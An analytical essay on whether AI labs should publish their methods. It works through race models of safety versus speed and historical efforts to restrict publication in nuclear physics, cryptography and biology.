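Publishing AI methods can shrink a leading laboratory's head start, leaving it less time for safety work. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) weighs this danger against the benefits of sharing.

### Short-run benefits and long-run dangers

Bostrom distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. When he uses the word alone, he means publishing code and research freely and promptly.

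Nick Bostrom favoured almost every kind of openness in the short run. Software and ideas cost very little to copy, so free release lets more people use techniques that already exist. He expected the gain to be small, because companies such as Google and Facebook were already presenting much of their research at conferences. He also expected faster progress in AI to do more good than harm for some time, through safer roads, better healthcare and economic growth. Code for autonomous weapons was an exception.

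The effect on research over several years is harder to predict. Like the critics of total research transparency, Bostrom thought forcing every company to share could discourage innovation. But companies have a reason to publish even without a rule, since it helps them attract talented young researchers who want to build a reputation. He thought a single laboratory that chose to be more open would probably speed up progress, but he could not say whether a rule requiring openness from every laboratory would.

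His long-run worry is about superintelligent AI. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the front. Suppose a new system needs six months of extra work before its makers can control it. A leader with a year's head start has time to do that work, but if the lead is only a month, a less careful developer will overtake a leader who stops to do it. The leader has the same problem if the safe version of the system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

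Openness could also make AI safer. Bostrom suggests that outside experts may improve safety more than performance, because a laboratory can fool itself more easily about its system's safety than about its capability. Openness also makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself. Bostrom favours openness about safety techniques and goals, is undecided about capabilities, and worries most about sharing code and science in the final stages of the race.

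A laboratory could publish freely now and stop when the danger grows. Bostrom points out that if a laboratory keeps this option, its openness is no longer a credible promise to share the benefits later. OpenAI's turn to secrecy after its early promises shows how easily a laboratory can use this option.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

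A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If enmity is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Capabilities range from 0 to µ, so a larger µ makes capability matter more compared with recklessness. A team that abandons all precautions gains one point. That point rarely changes the winner when µ is 10, but when µ is 0.1, the most reckless team almost always wins.

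Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. They do this for three settings: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's.

When all capabilities are known, only the top two teams matter. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only with a safety level below *s* − Δ. It would then succeed with a probability just under *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Cutting safety therefore gains it nothing as long as

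*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. It therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety is then 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. The runner-up's expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it lets the leader win, and at most 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it overtakes. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the runner-up could get almost 0.3 by overtaking and only 0.25 by holding back, so it would overtake.

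The example agrees with the formula in the paper. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) obtain the same result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, as a special case of a broader model. Their formulas also give the runner-up's safety, which is 0.2 here. At that level the two scores are equal, so the leader would lose the race if it were any more cautious.

Armstrong and colleagues also average the risk over all the capabilities the teams might have. For two teams, their formulas give these results:

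| Range of capability (µ) | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger. Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but it is hardly an option for a company that tests its own models. Such a company can more realistically choose whether to reveal its capabilities to rivals. Doing so raises the risk in both rows where µ is 2, makes no difference in one of the others and lowers the risk in the remaining one. They acknowledge this exception in the body of the paper but not in the abstract.

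Adding teams usually raises the risk, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. If µ and enmity are both 1 and all capabilities are known, the risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

### Knowing a rival's capability and receiving its methods

Publishing test scores and publishing training methods affect a race differently, though debates about openness often treat them as the same kind of disclosure. Test scores show rivals how strong a laboratory is, which in the model changes how cautious the teams choose to be. Sharing a training method makes rivals stronger, so in the model it changes the lead.

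Suppose two teams have enmity 0.5 and capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. If each knows only its own capability, then by the formula for that setting, each team's safety is its capability divided by 1.5. The leader's safety is therefore 0.6, and the risk is 40%. If both publish their capabilities, the leader learns that it leads by only 0.2, and the risk rises to 60%.

Now suppose the weaker team's capability is 0.1. If capabilities are secret, the leader behaves as before and the risk is still 40%. If they are public, the leader can see that it is 0.8 ahead, so it chooses complete safety and still wins. Publishing test scores therefore makes a close race more dangerous and a one-sided race safer.

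Sharing methods can raise the risk by narrowing the lead. If the leader's published research raises the runner-up's capability from 0.7 to 0.8, the lead halves to 0.1. With capabilities public, the leader's safety then falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. A method that helped both teams equally would leave the lead and the risk unchanged.

But sharing may also reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues list shared technology among the ways to build trust, and warn that secrecy can hinder agreements. If publication halved both the lead and the enmity, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4. A company that gives its rivals code but no share in the profits might shorten its lead without earning much goodwill. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise to share extreme profits from AI. Such a promise could reduce enmity without giving away any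 methods.

This model cannot be used to test the AI Futures Project's claim that shared algorithms remove the incentive to race, because teams receive their capability by chance and cannot invest to increase it.

### Races that luck can decide

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck, and use the term "decisiveness" for how reliably the better performer wins. In their formula, a team that scores 0.2 higher than its rival wins 55% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 77% at 6 and 98% at 20.

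When luck matters a great deal, a team gains little by cutting safety, and publishing capabilities is safer than keeping them private. When enmity is high and the race is highly decisive, so that a slight advantage settles it, publishing capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In one simulation with enmity at 0.9, keeping capabilities private became safer at a decisiveness of about 6.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in a new field and high when a technology improves on an existing one. If so, openness about capabilities becomes more dangerous as a field matures. Frontier laboratories may be in a fairly decisive race now, because they can often forecast how a larger version of a model will perform. However, nobody has measured decisiveness for AI.

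The paper illustrates the model with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles without proving that they had them. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, so the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information might have prevented this race. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, also in 1957, showed publicly that the two countries were close and made the United States speed up its own programme.

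These cases show that beliefs about a rival can speed up a programme, but they are weak evidence about safety because the paper does not measure how many precautions either country gave up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) more directly supports the idea that a trailing competitor takes risks, though its idealised game leaves out most of what a laboratory has to consider.

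A bigger lead may not always be safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a country that trails in a risky technology waits until it catches up before using the technology, provided that the country is not very capable or that hostility is moderate. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a 2021 model by Stafford and others, a wider gap is more dangerous when enmity is high and less dangerous when it is low. Publishing methods could then reduce the risk between bitter enemies by narrowing the gap, which is the opposite of what Armstrong's formula implies.

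### If more than one developer can prosper

The race in *Racing to the Precipice* has one winner. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether the first developer of very capable AI would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Without that advantage, winning is worth less, and racing is no longer the best response to everything other developers might do. The paper accepts that AI that rapidly improves itself could produce such an advantage, but adds that this would also make losing control more likely.

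*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that both keep earning profits, which rise with a firm's own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. Either firm can slow down, pause and start again. The paper considers a September 2026 proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development so that safety work could catch up.

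Suppose two evenly matched firms' profits grow by 10% a year if both race, and by 6% if both slow to the pace of safety research, which advances at 60% of racing speed. Racing adds 4 percentage points to yearly growth, so if it also brings a constant yearly risk of disaster above 4%, the firms would earn more by slowing down together.

Each firm may still be tempted to pull ahead alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low. At intermediate risk, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects the other to do. When the risk is high, racing is not an equilibrium, even without an enforced agreement.

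In this model, secrecy about capabilities makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide a new system until deployment, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to each other over time, so that model leaves out this benefit of disclosure.

A race can also be more dangerous when several developers create risk than when only the winner does. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a race between two countries in which the loser also runs risky tests. If neither country knows its own capability, enmity is 0.9, and both contribute equally to overall safety, each chooses a safety level 45% lower than it would if only the winner's mattered. Caution still slows each country down, but it now affects only half of the risk.

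### If developers can make agreements

In the example with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, both teams would be better off if they agreed on complete safety. The leader would still win, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, while the runner-up's would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. But if the leader kept its promise, the runner-up could cheat and win by cutting its safety to just below 0.8, which would give it an expected payoff of almost 0.8.

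The agreement therefore depends on someone checking each team's precautions. Information about precautions can make everyone safer even in a race where information about capabilities would do harm. If an embedded evaluator or another trusted inspector does the checking, it need not reveal methods to rivals. Sharing methods could also do harm by bringing more developers near the front, which Bostrom says makes agreement harder.

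Firms might also stop without a formal agreement if they can watch each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms develop a dangerous technology until they decide to stop for good. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where a firm would want to stop even if its rival stood still. If they find out too slowly, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

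Whether faster monitoring helps depends on how much the firms trust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, however quickly the firms learn about each other. When trust is intermediate, somewhat faster monitoring can make things worse, because each firm can wait until it sees the other stop, so neither wants to go first. Stopping at once becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is fast enough.

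Competition can also destroy the openness that such restraint needs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), firms choose whether to reveal a success, and technology can spread to a rival only if one of them succeeds early in the race. Voluntary publication may therefore stop before rivals most need to see each other's work. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

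### If safety costs less speed

In most of these models, precautions put a team at a disadvantage. In *To regulate or not* (2019), another model of an AI race, safe development is also slower and more expensive. The risk depends heavily on the size of this disadvantage. If complete safety reduced capability by half a point instead of one, Armstrong's runner-up would have to cut its safety twice as far to overtake. The leader could then choose a safety level of up to 2Δ/*e*. In the example with a lead of 0.2, its safety would double to 0.8 and the risk would fall from 60% to 20%. If safety didn't reduce capability at all, every team would choose complete safety and the size of the lead would not matter.

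This is the best argument in the model for publishing safety techniques. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster safety progress makes restraint more likely, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

Some safety techniques also improve the product. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents and attract customers, so publishing it could help a rival catch up. If the method halved both the cost of safety and the leader's advantage, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4. Bostrom allows for this problem by supporting the sharing of safety techniques only if they do not reveal too much about the rest of the system.

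## How physics, cryptography and biology have limited publication

Nuclear physicists, cryptographers and biologists have all tried to keep dangerous findings out of print. Their methods have included private agreement, a secrecy law, review by a government agency or a board of experts, and conditions on research grants. These methods differ mainly in who decides and how easily a scientist can ignore the decision.

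### Private agreement among physicists

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from the Nazis to England, began looking for a way to release the energy inside atoms. If a particle called a neutron could make an atom emit two neutrons, each could strike another atom, creating a chain reaction that would grow very quickly. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, found scientific secrecy alien and suspected he wanted the patent for money.

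Their doubts were reasonable at the time. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), the historian points out that nobody then knew of any process that would behave as Szilard's patent required. Szilard was asking for an agreement early enough for it to work, when most physicists could not yet see a need for one.

In January 1939 Szilard learned that scientists had split the uranium atom. If each split, or fission, released enough neutrons to cause more than one further split, the resulting chain reaction might make a bomb possible. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" He considered a chain reaction unlikely and thought the cautious course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought caution meant assuming the worst.

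On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose laboratory in Paris was also studying fission. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled urging that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if uranium did emit neutrons. He told Joliot to expect a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

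The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the journal *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another refugee physicist, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay publication.

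At the end of March Szilard's circle cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record the date but delay printing until the authors were sure the results were harmless. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would receive copies. The plan protected scientists' claims to priority, and many of them accepted it. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that a bomb was feasible or that secrecy would hold, but he went along with the plan.

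Joliot refused. According to Weart, his group had several reasons:

- Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists.
- The group did not expect everyone to honour a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group.
- If others published first, the group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power.
- Private copies would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.
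- An American press release had wrongly suggested that the Washington group had already published their discovery.

*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history of 1945, attributes the refusal mainly to one letter in the *Physical Review*. Weart's longer list of reasons is more convincing because he used the participants' papers and interviewed one of Joliot's collaborators. It also suggests that the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

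Columbia then released its papers, and on 22 April Joliot's group published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it is. The physicist George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and three scientists in Germany sent two separate letters to ministries. Official research programmes followed in both countries, and the paper may have influenced Soviet scientists too.

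The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), a summary of Katja Grace's study of Szilard for the institute, goes further and blames Joliot's paper for starting several countries' nuclear weapons programmes. Weart's evidence supports a narrower claim, since the first programmes studied nuclear energy in general. German scientists already knew about fission, which chemists in Berlin had helped to discover. If Joliot had agreed to Szilard's plan, it might have delayed those letters, but nobody can say by how long.

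This is a real example of the unilateralist's curse that Bostrom and colleagues described. Most of the groups had agreed to delay publication, but the group least worried about bombs published, which decided the matter for all of them.

### A committee to read papers before publication

The outbreak of war in September 1939 persuaded scientists in Britain, France and Germany to stop publishing on fission, but Americans continued. When Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee for help in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

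Szilard had already withheld his own calculations on a nuclear reactor. He persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis, and Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that predicted how a reactor could produce a new element suitable for bombs. Then, in June, two physicists at Berkeley who had not seen the connection with fission published an experiment showing the first step of the process Turner had predicted. Voluntary restraint therefore needs someone with a wider view of the field, because authors may not recognise the danger in their own work.

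In the spring of 1940, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a committee to review papers before publication. It worked through the National Research Council, an American scientific body, and Breit headed its group on uranium. Journal editors sent him papers they were unsure about publishing. He usually circulated these to the group's members, who included the physicists Eugene Wigner and George Pegram and the chemist Harold Urey, and then told the editors what the group had decided. The group let harmless papers through, but it could hold back whole papers and send them only to a limited number of researchers. Breit told authors he expected their work to be published eventually, with its original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit.

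The committee had no legal power. The Smyth Report nevertheless calls it very successful, and Weart agrees that it kept vital information inside the country well before the United States entered the war. Much of this success was due to circumstances. Nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor's office at the *Physical Review*. German troops were defeating France, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. Most physicists soon moved into war work, so the committee had almost nothing left to read.

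Stopping publication can also reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals no longer carried work on fission. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

Wellerstein traces the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, back to these arrangements. Between 1939 and 1943, control passed from individual scientists to journals, then to civilian officials and finally to the army. The people who set up the early system thought it would be temporary. Even military planners expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war, but much of it never did.

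### Whether withheld graphite results hindered Germany

The strongest claim for the physicists' secrecy concerns graphite, a form of carbon. The reactors of the time needed a material that slowed neutrons without absorbing many of them. Candidates included graphite and heavy water, which is rare and expensive to make. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it very low. Szilard wanted the figure kept secret. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram, who oversaw the Columbia group, asked him not to publish.

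German physicists later measured a much higher figure than Fermi had and chose heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart therefore suggests that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024), Park, Herzele and Koeth give a different explanation of the German decision. They translated 13 German documents, recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data, and concluded that the graphite the physicist Walther Bothe tested in January 1941 really was unsuitable. By their corrected figures, it contained almost twice as much neutron-absorbing impurity as the worst American sample and nearly five times as much as the best.

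Bothe wrongly blamed the carbon itself for some of the absorption. But his colleague Wilhelm Hanle found the impurities a few months later, and a German army review in February 1942 mentioned them. The army still rejected graphite because it considered a purer kind practically impossible to make. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, and needed its other coke for steel. The Americans also nearly gave up on graphite before they found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania.

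These findings concern the secrecy only indirectly, but they weaken Weart's claim considerably. If Fermi had published, Bothe's colleagues would probably have suspected impurities sooner. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German programme, had already predicted a value for carbon as low as Fermi's, so a published measurement would have supported him against Bothe. Germany would still have lacked the raw material, though with an earlier warning it might have had more time to look for some. Park and colleagues also think Fermi's figure was close to the modern one by luck, because errors in his experiment made ordinary graphite look better than it was.

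MIRI's summary similarly concludes that Szilard's efforts as a whole probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for other reasons. Secrecy also affected friendly countries. Weart notes that French scientists who escaped to Britain, and the British after them, thought carbon an unlikely choice, and that Fermi's result could have changed their direction too.

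### A law that makes information secret from the start

After the war the United States replaced voluntary restraint with a law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and its successor of 1954, created a category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the nuclear material they need, and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. The definition does not depend on who produced the information or where they found it, so it can be read to cover even a weapon design that a private citizen works out at home. People therefore call such information "born secret".

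The Act requires officials, now at the Department of Energy, to decide from time to time which data they can release "without undue risk to the common defense and security" (US Code, *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, 2021). It also forbids anyone to disclose Restricted Data if they have reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign country.

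The government tested this power in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a political magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. He said he had used only unclassified sources, and he and his editor wanted to show that official secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication. It conceded that some of the information was public but argued that Morland had combined ideas that nobody had published together before.

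In March, Judge Robert Warren sided with the government in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979). He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He noted, as an example, that French physicists in the 1930s overlooked a simple point about chain reactions and no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

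Warren also rejected the argument that other countries would get the bomb eventually, because a delay can matter a great deal when the weapon could kill so many people. Only five countries had a hydrogen bomb at the time, which by his count was 26 years after the first American test. He saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it might help to cause a nuclear war.

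This argument is hard to answer when the feared harm is large enough, which is also its weakness, because a judge who cannot estimate the probability of disaster could use it to suppress almost anything connected with a terrible weapon. Warren did call for great scepticism about requests to suppress publication, and he was impressed by a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists that the two sides settle the matter outside court.

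The injunction stopped the magazine from publishing, but the information came out anyway. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator to point out published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers then printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the secret in another letter, which the *Madison Press Connection* published in September. The government dropped its case the next day, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. An appeals court cancelled the injunction, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

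The case therefore ended without a higher court deciding whether the government can apply the law to someone who never had access to official secrets. But it showed that the law works poorly once enough outsiders can piece together the secret from public sources. Trying to suppress the information made matters worse, because newspapers learned from each new order which documents to look for.

The law has probably done more to protect details known only inside weapons laboratories. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, wrote to President Truman in September 1945 that the secret of the bomb lay mainly in construction details and manufacturing processes. He thought the United States could not hide the underlying science from the Soviet Union without also hiding it from most American scientists.

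### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

In the 1970s university researchers began publishing important work on cryptography, the design and breaking of codes. Until then, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had employed most of the country's experts. Its officials feared that foreign governments would use the research to make their messages unreadable.

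Early attempts to compel secrecy in cryptography provoked a backlash. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that its members might break arms-export rules by discussing their work at international meetings. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and withdrew it after he and his university protested. The House Committee on Government Operations examined secret patents, public cryptography and Restricted Data in a single report.

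The American Council on Education, an association of universities, then brought academics and NSA officials together in a study group, which recommended voluntary prepublication review in 1981. Authors would send papers on cryptography to the NSA, which could ask them to change or withhold passages it considered harmful to national security. An advisory committee would consider disputes, but authors could publish whatever the outcome. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought that even a voluntary system would restrain research and that the case for it was weak.

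Some researchers took part, but the scheme could do little to stop anyone determined to publish. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by its employee Ralph Merkle describing two new methods of encryption. The NSA asked the company not to publish, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But someone who had received the paper for review gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it on the internet. The scheme gradually fell out of use.

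The main fault in having the NSA review cryptography papers was that the agency, though it had the knowledge to recognise a sensitive paper, also benefited when other people's codes were weak. Researchers could not easily tell whether an objection protected the country or just made the agency's work easier, and the agency could not explain its reasons without revealing secrets. Banks and software companies needed strong encryption, so publication clearly helped defenders, and cryptographers had good reasons to want the opposite of what the NSA wanted. Breit's committee had not faced this conflict, because it worked among people in the same field who had a common enemy. Researchers outside the United States were also free to ignore the NSA arrangement.

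### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus has killed many of the people known to have caught it but rarely spreads between humans. Each group had produced a modified version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. The researchers wanted to know whether such a virus could arise in nature. Critics feared that someone would copy the work or that the virus would escape from a laboratory.

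The US National Institutes of Health, which had funded both groups, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice. This board of outside experts could recommend changes but not order them. In December 2011 the government announced that the board had recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board had never recommended such cuts before. The journals, *Nature* and *Science*, delayed the papers while they considered the advice.

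The plan required someone to give the missing details to scientists and health officials with a legitimate need for them. Nobody had a workable system for choosing these people or stopping them from passing the details on, and export-control and freedom-of-information laws made such a system harder to create. Fouchier had already described his main result at a conference. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded that publishing the full papers after a delay would be better than publishing them with parts removed.

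The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions of the papers and new information. Fouchier had clarified that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than many readers had assumed. The members voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that officials had arranged the meeting in a way that favoured publication. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*, and he applied under protest. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

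The board had good access to experts but very little time and no practical way to share a redacted result. It saw the papers after the researchers had done the work, told colleagues about it and chosen their journals. In January 2012, leading flu scientists announced a voluntary pause in this kind of research. The pause lasted about a year and probably reduced the immediate risk of accidents more than the argument over the text did.

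Redaction also depends on reviewers knowing which details matter. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and researchers, describes how an AI laboratory might publish the parts of a finding that it considers harmless, and a student might then work out the rest from them.

### Conditions on research money

The dispute persuaded American officials to examine dangerous biology earlier. In March 2012, as the advisory board met again, the US government issued a policy on dual-use research of concern. Agencies had to review the projects they funded on 15 dangerous microbes and toxins, and look for seven kinds of experiment, such as those that might make a disease harder to treat. If a project raised concerns, the agency and the researchers had to agree on a plan to reduce the risk, which could cover how to communicate the results. If the plan was not enough, the agency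 could ask for redaction, consider classifying the work or stop paying for it.

A second policy, issued in 2014 and in force from 2015, required universities and other institutions to set up their own review committees. In October 2014 the government also paused new funding for certain experiments that could make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for research that might create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

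In May 2024 the White House published a single policy to replace these separate rules. It covered more microbes and toxins. Researchers would first assess whether their work needed review, and their institutions would check that assessment. For the most dangerous projects, government departments would decide whether to fund the work. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials, by executive order, to replace the existing research policy within 120 days. He also ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful, in countries such as China, and to suspend it elsewhere until the new policy was ready. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal funding for life-science research for up to five years. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement, so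 researchers continued to work under the old policy.

A funder can intervene before a dangerous result exists, and a scientist who depends on a grant has a strong reason to comply. But a rule that is too narrow lets dangerous work go ahead, and one that is too broad can delay vaccine research and outbreak monitoring. Conditions on American grants also have little force over a company that pays for its own experiments or a laboratory that another government supports. The 2025 order called for officials to develop a strategy on research without federal funding, which is part of this gap.

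### A public warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, as gloves do, and life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and the scientists who study the possibility think it is at least a decade away.

In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria. They argued that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise the bacteria, and that natural predators might be unable to control them. If mirror bacteria escaped, they might spread widely and cause lethal infections in many species. The group also published a supporting technical report of about 300 pages. Some members, including Adamala, had previously worked towards creating mirror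 cells.

The 2024 paper "Confronting risks of mirror life" recommended that researchers not create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders refuse to support work aimed at creating them. It did not call for an end to all research on mirror molecules, some of which could make useful drugs. Scientists, funders and officials discussed the proposal at international meetings in 2025.

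Publishing a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science* carried a risk, since Bostrom had cautioned that drawing attention to a harmful idea can save an attacker the work of finding it. The risk was acceptable because making a mirror bacterium would still take highly skilled groups years of work. The people best able to do that work were also the most likely to read *Science*, and many of them had not considered the danger. A secret warning would have missed a researcher who came to dangerous work for innocent reasons, as the Berkeley physicists did in 1940.

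It is too early to say whether the warning about mirror bacteria has worked, because no one would have finished making one by now anyway. But it had advantages that Szilard lacked in 1935. Well-known specialists wrote it and offered detailed evidence, and nobody had to give up a valuable product or a discovery already made.

### Which of these conditions AI research shares

Szilard's plan nearly worked because few laboratories could do the decisive experiment. Only the groups in Paris and New York were pursuing it seriously, although both believed they had many competitors. Frontier AI also has relatively few leading developers. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) counts five major research groups and several smaller ones, and predicts new laboratories every year. Some developers of open-weight models are now only months behind the leaders.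 An agreement among the top companies might therefore delay the spread of a new method, but a single capable outsider could still publish it.

It is too late for laboratories to agree to withhold the basic methods of AI, because companies and universities published them years ago. Laboratories could still withhold a future discovery if they recognised its importance in time. They would also need to agree before any of them had a result to announce, since Joliot's group became much harder to persuade once it had one.

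Physics and biology journals could enforce a delay because researchers depended on them for recognition. AI researchers have other outlets. Conference organisers can set conditions for the papers they accept, but a laboratory can immediately post a paper or a model on its own website. Wasil and colleagues recommend storing sensitive findings in private repositories that record the date, much as Szilard wanted journals to do. This would help academics who fear losing credit for a discovery, but it would do less for companies, whose rewards come mainly from customers and investors.

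Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium or pure graphite. Someone who reads about a training method cannot build a frontier model without them, just as a reader of Morland's article could not build a bomb in a basement. The AI Futures Project relies on chip controls for this reason, but those controls would do much less once someone released the finished weights.

AI research has no public funder equivalent to the National Institutes of Health. Private companies pay for most frontier development, so a government cannot control it by attaching conditions to research grants. A government could attach similar conditions to its own contracts or to the use of public computing centres, but companies that needed neither could refuse. A law could bind every company in one country, but it would raise the constitutional question that the *Progressive* case left open.

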